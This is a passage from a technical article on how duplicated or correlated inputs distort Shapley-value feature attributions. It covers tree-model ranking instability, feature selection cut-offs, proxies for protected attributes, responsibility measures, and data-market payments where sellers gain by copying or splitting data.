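With T trees, the input chosen first then gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and each of the others gets (1 − ρ²) times as many, which gives the ratio. Caraker and colleagues compared it with the split counts of real boosted trees, using ten inputs in two correlated groups:

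| Correlation | Theory | Trees with one split | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

The formula's estimates are far too high for near copies and too low for weakly correlated inputs. One reason is that a single split captures only part of an input's signal. Replacing ρ² with about 0.6ρ² fits the trees with one split reasonably well, but no such correction fits the deepest trees. The scores also aren't proportional to the split counts. The score per split typically varies by 35% to 66% of its average. Caraker and colleagues advise treating the formula as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is less accurate than that for trees of depth 3 at a correlation of 0.95.

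The infinite ratio given for lasso at any positive correlation assumes that lasso keeps exactly one input from each correlated group, which it often doesn't. Suppose two standardised inputs both have a coefficient of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. With unlimited data and a mild penalty, lasso gives them equal weights slightly below 1, so the ratio is 1.

Random forests train their trees independently, so no early choice influences later trees. If the inputs in a group are interchangeable, each receives the same number of splits on average, and chance differences shrink relative to the total as the number of trees, T, grows. The ratio is 1 plus a term of order 1/√T. Caraker and colleagues present this argument informally and do not test it. It implies that a large forest's scores for two copies will be nearly equal, even if their order changes with every retraining.

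### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common unstable rankings are. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each dataset, changing only the random seed, and examined every pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for any such pair, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two inputs in the less common order. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for the rest.

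The result shows that rankings often change, but it doesn't show that 68% of datasets contain near copies, because a correlation of 0.5 is far from duplication. One unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, so datasets with many inputs have many more chances to qualify. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will miss many unstable pairs, but such a small sample also produces false alarms. If the less common ordering of a pair has a true rate of 5%, it still has a 7.5% chance of appearing in three or more of 20 models. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they varied independently, at least one would cross that threshold about 90% of the time.

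Rankings change when inputs are both correlated and similar in importance. In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei meet both conditions, and their order differed between boosted tree models 48% of the time. Correlated inputs can still have a stable ranking if one is much more important. In a set of 32,581 loans, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age's score was about three times as high and the order never changed.

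This can matter to the people a model is used to assess. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five income fields correlated at 0.7, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given for the refusal would have depended on which model was used.

### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is to train many models independently and average each input's score. If two copies are interchangeable, each scores higher in about half of the models, so their average scores approach a tie. The ranking is then stable but no longer complete, because it doesn't place one copy above the other. Averaging also reduces random variation in the scores, which makes it easier to rank inputs that do differ in importance.

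*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* tests a version that trains 200 models with varied settings and averages up to 30 that are accurate but use different inputs. On the breast cancer data, this raised the agreement between rankings from repeated runs from 0.376 to 0.925, where 1 is perfect. Averaging models that differed only in their random seeds reached about 0.86, so most of the improvement came from averaging itself. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, a single, much larger model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible ranking of all the methods tested.

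Averaging over a finite number of models rarely produces an exact tie, so sorting by average score would still put one copy first arbitrarily. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a tie unless the difference is about twice its standard error. Near copies may also differ slightly in importance, and it can take many models to establish which matters more. For the perimeter and area of the nuclei, the order differed between averages of 10 models 45% of the time and between averages of 25 models 30% of the time. The paper reports no disagreement for averages of 50, but it used only 50 models in total, so there was no second set to compare. By the paper's formula, a disagreement rate of 5% would require about 120 models.

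The average also describes no particular model. If a lender uses f = x₁, a report that gives x₁ and x₂ half the credit each is wrong about how that lender's model works. An applicant refused by f needs the scores for f, even if the reason would have been different under a retrained model. The average is more useful to a scientist studying what predicts default, because f's use of one copy rather than the other is not evidence about borrowers.

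For f, if half of the retrained models use x₁ and the other half use x₂, the interventional scores average ½ each, the same as the conditional scores of any one model. But the two approaches can score other inputs differently. In the earlier example, A and B are worth 6 each alone and 8 together, and C is a copy of B. If A and B are independent, and half of the models use A and B while the other half use A and C, then A scores 4 in every model and the copies average 2 each. The conditional scores were 3.33 for A and 2.33 for each copy. Duplicating B lowers A's score only under the conditional method.

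## Does a small share mean that an input matters little?

Averaging over many retrained models can stabilize the ranking of two copies, but each copy still gets only part of the credit. If there are thirty copies, each may get 3%. A 3% share alone does not show that the model could do without an input. It also does not show that the input contains little information about the output, which is a separate claim.

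An input can matter to an output in at least three senses:

- Necessity: the output would change if this input alone were missing.
- Sufficiency: this input alone would produce the output.
- Dependence on information: the output would change if this input and all its copies were missing.

The removal score measures necessity, and the solo score measures sufficiency. Removing G, the input and all its copies, and calculating v(N) − v(N \ G) measures dependence on the information they share. A smoke sensor with nine copies is sufficient to set off the alarm but not necessary, yet the alarm depends completely on the information they share.

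The Shapley value averages over many sets of inputs, including the sets used for the solo and removal scores. According to *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) shows that each term in the Shapley formula measures how sufficient an input is when a particular set of other inputs is already available. The average of these terms doesn't show which sets produced the high ones.

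### Ten inputs under three rules

Suppose ten inputs are all present and the output is 1. Three different rules could have produced it:

- Any one input is enough, so v(S) is 1 for every nonempty set.
- The output is the average of the inputs. Each input equals 1 and counts as 0 when missing, so v(S) is the number of inputs in S divided by 10.
- All ten inputs are necessary, so v(S) is 1 only for the full set.

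| Rule | Solo score | Removal score | Shapley value | When an input adds to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | only if it arrives first |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | wherever it arrives |
| All are necessary | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | only if it arrives last |

When any one input is enough, a single input produces the full output of 1, and removing one of the ten changes nothing because the other nine remain. Under the average rule, a single input produces 0.1, and removing one of the ten lowers the output from 1 to 0.9. When all ten are necessary, a single input produces nothing, but removing one of the ten lowers the output from 1 to 0.

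The Shapley value is 0.1 in every row because the ten inputs are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1. Each input arrives first in a tenth of the orders and last in another tenth, so an input that contributes 1 only when it arrives first, or only when it arrives last, has the same average as one that always contributes 0.1. Removing an input with a 10% share could therefore leave the output unchanged, reduce it by a tenth or eliminate it. With a hundred inputs, each share would be 1%, but the possible loss would still range from nothing to the whole output.

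The table leaves out dependence on information because v alone does not determine which inputs are copies. Suppose the average rule applies to ten thermometers, and a missing reading counts as zero. Each thermometer has a 10% share, whichever room it is in. But removing all information about one room lowers the output by 0.1 if the thermometers are in ten different rooms, and by 1 if they are all in that room.

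### When necessity and sufficiency disagree

Several studies have checked whether the inputs with the highest scores are necessary or sufficient. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* argues that the top few may not explain a given prediction, and measures how sufficient the top one to nine inputs are in a credit dataset and a spam dataset. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tests necessity by letting only top-ranked inputs change, and sufficiency by holding them fixed while the others change.

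Letting all the top inputs change together increased the measured necessity, but holding them all fixed did not increase the measured sufficiency. Copies near the top of the ranking could explain the increase in necessity, because changing one copy leaves the others intact. But necessity could also increase without copies, because letting more inputs change gives more ways to alter a prediction.

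*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) proposes that, ideally, the top-ranked input should be both the most necessary and the most sufficient, with both properties declining down the ranking. Redundancy can make this impossible. Suppose input A is worth 0.4, input B is worth 0.6, and their values add up to 1. If the data contain a copy of B, the scores are:

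| Input | Solo score | Removal score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Copy of B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

A is the most necessary input, while B and its copy are the most sufficient. No single ranking can put both the most necessary input and the most sufficient input first, so failing this test does not show that an attribution method is wrong.

### Cut-offs can discard a whole group

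Analysts often use scores to decide which inputs to keep. *MinShap* describes the usual procedure as ranking inputs by the average size of their Shapley values and applying a threshold the user chooses, generally without statistical guarantees.

Suppose thirty identical inputs each receive 3% of the credit and one other input receives the remaining 10%. An analyst who discards every input below 5% keeps only that other input. If the two sources of information contribute additively to performance, a model refitted on the remaining input loses 90% of the original performance. Keeping any one of the thirty copies would have prevented this loss.

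If duplicated inputs split 90% of the credit equally, each reaches a 5% cut-off only when there are at most 18 of them, since 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. With 19, each gets 4.7%, and the cut-off removes them all. Even if the group has all the credit, its members fall below the cut-off when there are more than 20. The analyst can avoid losing the whole group by discarding one input at a time and recalculating. Each removal raises the shares of the remaining copies, until 18 are left with 5% each. These preserve the information, although one copy would be enough.

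*MinShap* replaces the average of an input's marginal contributions with the minimum, and keeps only inputs whose minimum is above zero. It assumes that if an input adds nothing to one set of inputs, it adds nothing to any larger set. Under this assumption, the minimum is zero exactly when the removal score is zero. All thirty copies would therefore score zero, and discarding them together would lose the same 90%.

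The minimum also doesn't distinguish between two of the ten-input rules, because it is 0 under both. When any one input is enough, an input adds nothing if another has already arrived. When all ten are necessary, an input adds nothing unless it arrives last. The assumption behind *MinShap* excludes this second case.

Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, found a similar problem in medical data. They used models that add up a separate function of each input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs. An input's score is the average absolute value of its function's output. To score a group, they add its members' outputs for each case, then average the absolute values of these sums. These scores are not Shapley values, but the software is designed to divide a shared signal evenly between highly correlated inputs.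 In a simulation with a million rows and an exact copy of one input, the original and the copy each received about half of the group's score.

One of their models used 23 measurements of brain networks and 131 other inputs to predict symptoms such as fear, anxiety and sadness. The data came from 1,396 visits by 521 participants aged 12 to 18. The most important of nine groups of inputs covered life events and childhood trauma, but only five of its inputs were among the top 20. Twelve inputs in this group classified life events by whether they were chronic, whether they were controllable and whether their outcome was positive, negative or ambiguous. These twelve were highly correlated, and each had a fairly low score.

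Adding up the scores of copies doesn't show whether the model needs the group as a whole either. When Bosschieter and colleagues trained the model on only the top three groups, it was almost as accurate as with all nine. The other six groups had substantial scores, but the top three apparently contained most of their useful information.

In *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), researchers combined Shapley-based scores with a correlation check. They looked for highly correlated pairs among the 25 highest-ranked inputs and removed the lower-ranked input from each pair, unless it was in the top ten, until they had a list of 20. They protected the top ten because removing one of them often made the model worse. This method reduces repetition within the list, but it cannot recover a group of correlated inputs that all rank below 25th.

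### A protected attribute and its proxies

Copying a strong input can also rank it below a weaker one. In the example of three coin flips, copying moved the most informative input from first place to last. The same happens with two inputs whose additive values are 0.9 and 0.1 if ten identical columns carry the stronger one, because each column then gets only 0.09.

Splitting credit among duplicates matters when the input is a protected attribute such as ethnicity. Suppose information about ethnicity accounts for 40% of a lender's model, and four other inputs are such close proxies that they act as copies. Under a conditional value function, ethnicity and each proxy would get 8%. If three unrelated inputs have 20% each, ethnicity ties with its proxies for last place, although the five inputs together have twice the share of any unrelated input.

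The 8% could mislead an auditor into concluding that ethnicity plays a minor role, or into recommending that the lender delete the column. If the lender deletes it and retrains the model, each of the four proxies gets 10% and the decisions can stay exactly the same. The group total of 40% is closer to what the auditor wants to know, but calculating it requires knowing which inputs are proxies.

The second medical study by Bosschieter and colleagues shows how hard this can be with real data. They predicted deaths within 90 days of hip replacement for 105,336 patients in Pennsylvania. A group of neighbourhood measurements scored about eight times as high as race, and higher than age and sex combined. The group included median household income and the percentages of residents who were born abroad or did not speak English.

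If these measurements correlate with race, the neighbourhood group would get some of the credit for the information they share with it, lowering the score for race. Bosschieter and colleagues did not test how much of the group's score came from this overlap, so the factor of eight does not show that race carries only an eighth as much information about the risk of death.

### Ten times the score

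Verdinelli and Wasserman ask whether an input with ten times the Shapley value of another is really ten times as important. Suppose A and B are each worth 0.5 and their values add up, but ten columns carry B:

| Measure | A | Each column carrying B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Solo score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Removal score | 0.5 | 0 | undefined |
| Fall in v without the input and its copies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

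The Shapley values differ by a factor of ten only because B appears in ten columns. A and B are equally useful alone, and the model depends equally on the information from each. A is more necessary than any single column containing B, but the factor of ten doesn't measure that difference, because removing one of B's columns loses no information. If the analyst deleted nine of the ten, the ratio would fall to 1 without changing what the model can predict.

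Ratios can be meaningful when inputs do not overlap or interact. For the two taps filling a tub, every measure gives a ratio of 3 to 5. A reader can't tell from the scores alone whether the inputs are like the taps or like A and B.

### Several causes, each sufficient

Philosophers face the same difficulty with overdetermination, where an event has several causes and each would have been enough to produce it. If ten sensors detect smoke and each can sound the alarm by itself, the alarm would still have sounded without any one of them. Under a simple test of causation, where something counts as a cause only if the event would not have happened without it, none of the sensors caused the alarm to sound.

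Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, allow other facts to be changed before testing whether the outcome depends on a given cause. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of zero. In their main example, a candidate wins an election 11 to 0. Five voters have to switch before any one of the remaining six votes is decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, every winning vote is already decisive, so each voter who cast one has a degree of 1.

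When any one of ten inputs is enough, the other nine have to be removed before the output depends on the tenth, so the degree is 1/10. When all ten are necessary, no others have to be removed, so the degree is 1. The Shapley value is 0.1 in both cases. The definition applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, so the average rule needs a threshold. If the average must be at least 0.5, five inputs have to be removed before another is decisive, so the degree is 1/6.

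The sum of the inputs' degrees of responsibility is not fixed. For ten inputs, it is 1 when any one of them is enough and 10 when all are necessary. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that although the degree lies between 0 and 1, it does not behave like a probability. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure a system's fault tolerance. For example, if each of three components has a degree of 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two.

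This is useful for someone deciding how many sensors to install. But adding nine copies of a sensor lowers its degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/10, while its solo score stays at 1. A low degree of responsibility can mean that the system has many backups, even if its output depends completely on the information they share.

### Is equal division a solution?

Defenders of the Shapley value see the equal split as an advantage. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote Iooss and Prieur, who present the method as a remedy for correlation because it divides a group's joint contribution among its inputs. They also quote Williamson and Feng, who point out that earlier measures would give two collinear inputs a score of zero even when each predicts the outcome, while the Shapley value gives both the same positive score.

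An equal split is hard to fault as a way to divide credit among interchangeable inputs. If ten interchangeable sensors produce one alarm and their credit has to add up to 100%, nothing in v justifies giving one sensor more than another. The scores of 0.1 also show that the sensors contribute something, whereas removing them one at a time gives each a score of 0, which could suggest that none of them does. But it is a mistake to use the 0.1 to decide whether a sensor is necessary or how informative it is.

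Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that the Shapley value distributes the credit in this way but doubt that this solves the problem. Some of their objections would apply even if no inputs were copies. They question why importance should add up to a total, especially when inputs interact, and why a score should depend on every subset of the inputs, since most subsets give poor predictions.

Duplicated inputs are a reason to consider those less informative subsets. Once one of ten copies is available, the others add nothing, so the only way to see that each copy is informative is to add it to a set that contains none of them.

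They also say that a Shapley value of 7.2 has no clear interpretation, whereas a LOCO score is the increase in prediction error when an input is dropped. A Shapley value of 7.2 literally means that the input adds 7.2 on average when inputs are added in random order, but few practical decisions involve adding inputs that way. This objection applies even without copies, but copies make ratios of Shapley values especially misleading because those ratios depend on how many columns carry the same information.

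Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection that correlation distorts the scores does concern redundancy. They instead define a "decorrelated" LOCO score, the score an input would have if it were independent of the others. With exact copies, the data cannot determine this score, and its confidence interval would be infinitely long. They prefer to say that a copy's importance cannot be estimated, although they concede that the right answer is a matter of opinion.

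The data can determine how much a copy reveals about the outcome, because each copy predicts it as well as the whole group does.

### Relevant inputs with a score of zero

Another criticism uses examples in which all inputs are independent. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) consider sets of inputs whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever the other inputs are. Such a set is minimal if removing any member would end the guarantee. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that relevant inputs can have Shapley values of zero while irrelevant ones have higher values.

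Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with two inputs. With one choice of numbers, the model's outputs are:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both inputs are 1, x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant, because the output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If the four combinations of inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when neither input is available, 1 when only x₁ is available, and 1.25 when only x₂ is available.

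x₁ guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is zero because it raises the average output by 0.25 when added first and lowers it by 0.25 when added second. x₂ is irrelevant but gets all the credit, since its contributions of 0.5 and 0 average 0.25.

Here x₁ scores zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel out, not because it divides credit with copies that carry the same information. Grouping copies would not help, since there are none. A defender of the scores could also reply that they explain why the output is 1 rather than the average of 0.75, and that x₂ does affect that average. The criticism is strongest when a reader expects the scores to identify the inputs that guarantee a prediction.

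Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the flaw to the value function and keep the Shapley formula. They set v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output, or an output sufficiently close to it, and to 0 otherwise. With this function, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0 in the example. They compared these scores with those from the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, and found essentially no correlation between the two rankings of the most important inputs.

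The new value function ensures that irrelevant inputs always score zero, but it does not change the scores in the ten-input example. v(S) is 1 for every nonempty set when any one input guarantees the output, and only for the full set when all ten are necessary. Every input is relevant under both rules, so each still scores 0.1.

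## Can an input gain or lose credit by being copied?

As the number of copies grows, each copy's share falls, but their combined share can rise. This matters most when payment depends on the scores. Suppose two sellers offer the same data, worth 1, to a company training a model. Either seller's data alone would provide the full value, so each seller has a Shapley value of 1/2. The first seller opens a second account and lists the same data again. Each of the three identical listings now scores 1/3, so the first seller collects 2/3. With nine accounts, the first seller collects 9/10 and the rival 1/10, although the data are no more useful than before.

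With m accounts, the first seller collects m/(m + 1) of the credit, because the m + 1 identical listings split it equally. If the first seller has nine accounts, the rival can restore the even split by using nine too, which leaves the company with 18 listings of one dataset.

### Arriving earlier

Inputs usually overlap only partly, so we need a more general rule. Suppose m columns carry the same input, i, and there are n − 1 other inputs. Whatever order the columns are added in, only the first of the m copies contributes anything. The copies' total credit is therefore i's marginal contribution to the inputs added before that first copy, averaged over all orders.

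If every column arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1, a single column arrives at ½ on average, when half of the other inputs are present. The first of m identical columns arrives at 1/(m + 1) on average, so with nine columns, only a tenth of the other inputs are present on average. The chance that none of the n − 1 other inputs has arrived by then is m/(m + n − 1), which approaches 1 as m grows, so the group total approaches v({i}), the solo score.

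If there is only one other input, A, and m columns carry B, the rule is

group total of B = [m/(m + 1)] v(B) + [1/(m + 1)] [v(AB) − v(A)].

This is a weighted average of B's solo score and the removal score that B would have without copies. Each added copy shifts weight to the solo score. Here are the group totals for the three pairs of inputs used earlier to show how a copy affects A:

| Columns carrying B | Overlapping: 6 each, 8 together | Additive: 6 each, 12 together | Complementary: 2 each, 8 together |
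|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 6 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Limit | 6 | 6 | 2 |

When A and B overlap, B is worth more if it arrives before A, so copying B raises the total score of B and its copies. When A and B complement each other, B is worth more after A, so copying B lowers that total. Because all the scores add up to v(AB), A loses whatever B and its copies gain. In the overlapping case, A's score falls from 4 towards its removal score of 2.

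The coin-flip example from Catav and colleagues, y = f₁ AND (f₂ OR f₃), is complementary. On average, f₁ provides 0.55 bits if it arrives first, 0.66 after one of the other flips and 0.75 after both. Copying f₁ makes the smallest of these contributions more likely:

| Columns carrying f₁ | Chance that f₁ arrives first | After one other flip | After both | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.65 |
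| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 4/15 | 1/15 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 5/6 | 5/33 | 1/66 | 0.57 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

With four columns, each one's score is 77% lower than f₁'s original score, but the group total is only 9% lower. Most of the fall in the individual scores comes from dividing the credit among the columns. Adding the copies' scores therefore corrects most of the distortion, though the sum still depends on the number of copies.

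### When copying doesn't pay

Han, Tople and colleagues (2020), in *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation with Applications in Machine Learning Marketplaces*, study how to pay data sellers who might copy their data. In their market, v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the data from the sellers in S. They call a payment rule replication-robust if no seller can increase their total payment by listing the same data under more names.

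Their main theorem assumes diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that a seller's data never add more to a larger set of data than to a smaller set contained in it. It also assumes that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains another copy. Under these assumptions, a seller's total Shapley value never falls when they add a copy, and it approaches their solo score as they add more. The first copy brings the largest gain. For the two sellers with identical data, a second account adds 1/6 to the first seller's payment and a third adds 1/12.

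Han and colleagues also give an exact condition for when a rule that weights marginal contributions by set size is robust to copying. For every p, copying must not increase the total weight on sets of up to p other sellers. The Shapley value fails because copying moves weight to small sets, where diminishing returns make contributions largest.

They tested the theory by training neural networks on forest-cover records and on two collections of small photographs. In the forest test, five honest sellers held 1,000 records each, and a sixth listed 1,000 records under several names. The photograph tests had three or four honest sellers. In one version, each seller had photographs of different classes of object, and in another, all sellers had photographs of every class.

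The assumptions held approximately. Average contributions fell as the sets grew, and a copy contributed almost nothing to sets so large that they had to include another copy. In every market, the copying seller's share of the Shapley payments rose with the number of names it used. The size of the gain depends on how much the sellers' records overlap. If all six forest sellers had interchangeable records, using five names would raise the copier's share from 1/6 to 1/2. If their contributions simply added up, the copier would gain nothing.

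Removal scores are replication-robust, since a seller with a copy always gets zero. But two honest sellers who happen to have the same data also get zero. In the experiments, the scores were sensitive to randomness in training, because each score depends on a seller's contribution to just one set.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, often used to measure voting power, is an input's marginal contribution averaged over all sets of the other inputs, with equal weight on each set:

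Banzhaf value of i = (1/2^(n − 1)) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Suppose two sellers have the same data. The first seller contributes 1 to the empty set and 0 to the set containing the rival, so its average contribution is 1/2. If it opens a second account, each of its accounts has four possible sets of others and contributes only to the empty one. Each account scores 1/4, so the seller's total is still 1/2. If the seller has three accounts, each scores 1/8 and the total falls to 3/8.

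Under the Banzhaf value, each added copy doubles the number of sets over which scores are averaged. Existing copies contribute nothing to the new sets, so their scores halve. Together, m copies receive m/2^(m − 1) times the original score. This factor is 1 for one or two copies and then falls towards zero. Han and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf value is replication-robust.

| Accounts of the first seller | Shapley values: seller, rival | Banzhaf values: seller, rival | Sum of Banzhaf values | Seller's share of that sum |
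|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/8, 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 9/10, 1/10 | 9/512, 1/512 | 10/512 | 9/10 |

The Banzhaf values no longer add up to the value of the data. A second account doesn't increase the seller's total payment, but it halves the rival's. If the company instead divides a fixed budget in proportion to these values, the seller gets the same share as under the Shapley value, so copying again increases the seller's payment.

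Sellers whose data overlap only partly face a milder version of this problem. Take the overlapping pair from the first table, worth 6 each and 8 together. As B goes from one to four columns, the total Banzhaf score of its columns is 4, 4, 3 and 2, while A's score is 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. B's share of the sum is therefore 50%, 57%, 55% and 47%. Under a fixed budget, B's seller would gain from adding one or two copies but lose from adding three. Han and colleagues plotted their payments as percentages and wrote that this preserves the trend of the actual amounts, but it doesn't in either of these examples.

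They also propose a "robust Shapley value", which reduces the weight on small sets. Its payments can total less than v(N), but never more. In the market with identical data, the first seller would collect 1/2 with one account, 1/3 with two and 1/4 with three. The rival's payment would fall from 1/2 to 1/6 and then 1/12.

Both rules lower payments because they have no way to distinguish a false name from an honest seller. Three unrelated sellers with the same data produce the same v as two sellers, one of whom uses two accounts. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) avoids this by dropping symmetry and valuing groups of data in the order in which people produced them. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the original group's allocation fell to one half when the experimenters added a duplicate group and to one third when they added another. Under the ordered rule, the original kept its full value and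 the duplicates got zero. The ordered rule requires reliable records of who produced the data first, and it pays nothing to someone who later collects the same data independently.

### Altered copies and split datasets

A market could also try to find and remove duplicates. Han and colleagues point out that similarity checks can miss copies a seller has slightly altered. They show that small alterations gain the seller little if the payment rule is already robust. If an altered copy adds at most ε to any set that contains another altered copy, then m altered copies together earn at most mε more than exact copies would. With nine copies and ε = 0.01, the extra gain is at most 0.09.

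Sellers can also gain credit without copying anything, by splitting their data. Suppose two sellers each have 200 different records, and v is the square root of the number of records in hundreds. Together they are worth 2, and each has a Shapley value of 1. If one seller splits its records equally between two accounts, its total rises to 1.09 and the rival's falls to 0.91. This happens because the smaller datasets more often arrive when few records are present, which is when additional records are worth most.

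*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) notes that earlier valuation methods assume the units of data are fixed before valuation begins. It cites Lee and colleagues (2025) for the term "shell-company attacks", in which a provider splits data among several identities. It also considers near-duplicates and synthetic variants. A check for exact duplicates would not catch any of these.

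### Paying the sources of an AI-generated answer

Search engines that use a language model to write answers could pay the websites they draw on. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, propose a method for dividing such payments. A language model breaks the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, from 0 to 1. For each key point, the value of a set of sources is the highest score in the set:

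v(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ × (the highest score for key point j among the sources in S),

where wⱼ is the weight of key point j. The experiments gave all key points equal weight.

Because the Shapley value is additive, it can be calculated separately for each key point, and sorting the sources by score makes each calculation quick. On one set of questions that require combining facts from two sources, the method used 6.2% as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as an exact Shapley calculation. It agreed with human labels of the relevant sources almost as well, with an overlap score of 0.76, compared with 0.83 for the exact calculation.

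Suppose source A supports a key point completely, with a score of 1, and source B leaves minor gaps and scores 0.7. The two sources share the first 0.7 equally, and A gets the remaining 0.3 alone. A's Shapley value is 0.65 and B's is 0.35. If B's publisher puts the same article on more websites and the search engine retrieves them all, the first 0.7 has to be divided among more sources:

| Websites carrying B's article | A | Total for B's publisher |
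|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Limit | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With three websites, the publisher of the weaker article earns more than the publisher of the better one. This follows from Han and colleagues' theorem, because taking the highest score gives diminishing returns and a copy never raises that score. They had already illustrated the theorem with a value function of the same form, in which each customer uses the best available shop. In a simulation with ten shops and ten customers, they copied one shop up to 50 times, and the combined Shapley value of the shop and its copies rose towards the shop's solo score.

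Patel and colleagues write that taking the maximum avoids over-rewarding near-duplicates. That is true of the total, because a second copy doesn't make a key point worth more. But the copy still takes part of the payment from other sources that support the same point. If only one publisher supports a key point, copying gains nothing. The method removes repeated key points but not repeated sources, and Patel and colleagues did not test deliberate duplication of sources.

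One of the payment schemes that Patel and colleagues suggest divides a fixed budget in proportion to the scores. Under that scheme, the publisher's gain in score would earn it more money. Switching to the Banzhaf value would not reliably prevent this, because dividing a fixed budget can make copying profitable again.

They also consider raising a key point's value when several sources confirm it. In one version, a point with t fully supporting sources is worth 1 + λ(t − 1), where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = ½, two independent sources make the point worth 1.5 and earn 0.75 each. If one of the two publishers copies its content across three websites, the point has four supporting sources and is worth 2.5. Each source earns 0.625, so that publisher's total rises to 1.875, 2.5 times what it was. Under the original rule, the same copying would multiply the publisher's total by only 1.5, from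 0.5 to 0.75.

Patel and colleagues warn that confirmation is misleading when the sources are copies, syndicated articles or minor rewrites. They suggest removing duplicates, grouping similar sources or capping the reward. Scoring all copies of B's article as one source would keep their total at 0.35, however many websites carried it. Deciding which articles to group is difficult, since two reporters who independently confirm a fact may write very similar sentences.

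### One column recorded as several

Data preparation can have a similar effect without anyone trying to gain from it. Many models cannot take categories as input, so analysts use one-hot encoding, which replaces a column such as occupation with a 0-or-1 column for each category. For a yes-or-no question, this produces two columns that always determine each other, so they are exact copies under a conditional value function. If the question has the values of B in the overlapping example, the encoding raises its group total from 4 to 4.67.

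In a linear model with interventional scores, the group total stays the same, but its division among the inputs can be arbitrary. Suppose there are 15 equally common occupations, each with its own column. The model adds 1.5 to the output for one of them and nothing for the others. For someone in that occupation, its column scores 1.5 × 14/15 = 1.4 and the other 14 columns score zero. Adding 1 to all 15 weights and subtracting 1 from the model's constant term leaves every output the same, because each person has exactly one occupation. But the column for the person's own occupation now scores 2.33 and each of the others scores −0.07, though the total is still 1.4.

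Scoring the original column avoids this problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the encoding as part of the model, writing f(x) = g(T(x)), where T encodes the original inputs and g is the trained model. The attribution method then changes the original occupation value, and T converts it into a valid set of encoded columns. Changing the encoded columns separately could create a person with several occupations.

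Studies of another kind of re-encoding, grouping a numerical column into ranges, have found both large and small effects. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) divided age into ranges in an income dataset. Age became more important on average as the number of ranges grew, and in some cases its rank changed by up to 20 positions. Among people for whom age was already the most important input, its average score stayed about the same.

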